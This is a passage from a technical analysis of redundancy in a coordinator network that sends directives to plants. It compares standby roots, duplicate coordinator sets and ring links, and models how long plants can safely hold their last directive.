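| A complete second set of coordinators and links | 11 | 1,010 | 8 minutes |

The standby root achieves the most for the hardware it adds, since one extra controller and ten links halve the lost time. A complete second set needs about 100 times as many links, and its much better calculated result depends on the two sets failing independently. If a shared fault, such as a bad software update, disables both for just 0.01% of the time, a plant is without a path for about an hour a year instead of eight minutes. The second set should therefore have its own power supply and network, and receive software updates later than the first. Even then, it does not protect against a wrong directive that both sets deliver.

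Extra links also have side effects. A ring lets a region borrow stock through its neighbours when the root is missing, but a shortage in one region can then deplete its neighbours' stock. The owner has to check that the network is stable with and without these links. Messages that arrive by two routes may disagree, so the receiver needs a rule for choosing between them or a third source, as in the networks where each plant has several coordinators.

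Using the spare path only when necessary reduces the number of requests. Zhou and colleagues compared refetching evidence in every run with refetching it only after a failed check. In runs without faults, the second method saved two requests per run, or 13–15% of the total, without lowering the success rate.

Making plants less dependent on their coordinators may be cheaper still. Suppose interruptions last an hour on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. Only 1.8% of them then last more than four hours. If every plant can safely hold its last directive for four hours, the 35 hours a year without a path include only about 40 minutes in which a plant needs its coordinator. This improves on a standby root and requires no new links. But real interruptions can last much longer than this model predicts. Facebook's outage lasted more than five hours and Amazon's more than fourteen,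 so a four-hour reserve would have run out during both.

If a standby meant for such long interruptions breaks unnoticed just after a yearly test, it stays broken for almost a year. An owner who hands control to the standby once a month, at a quiet hour, would find the fault within a month and also learn whether the plants accept its directives.
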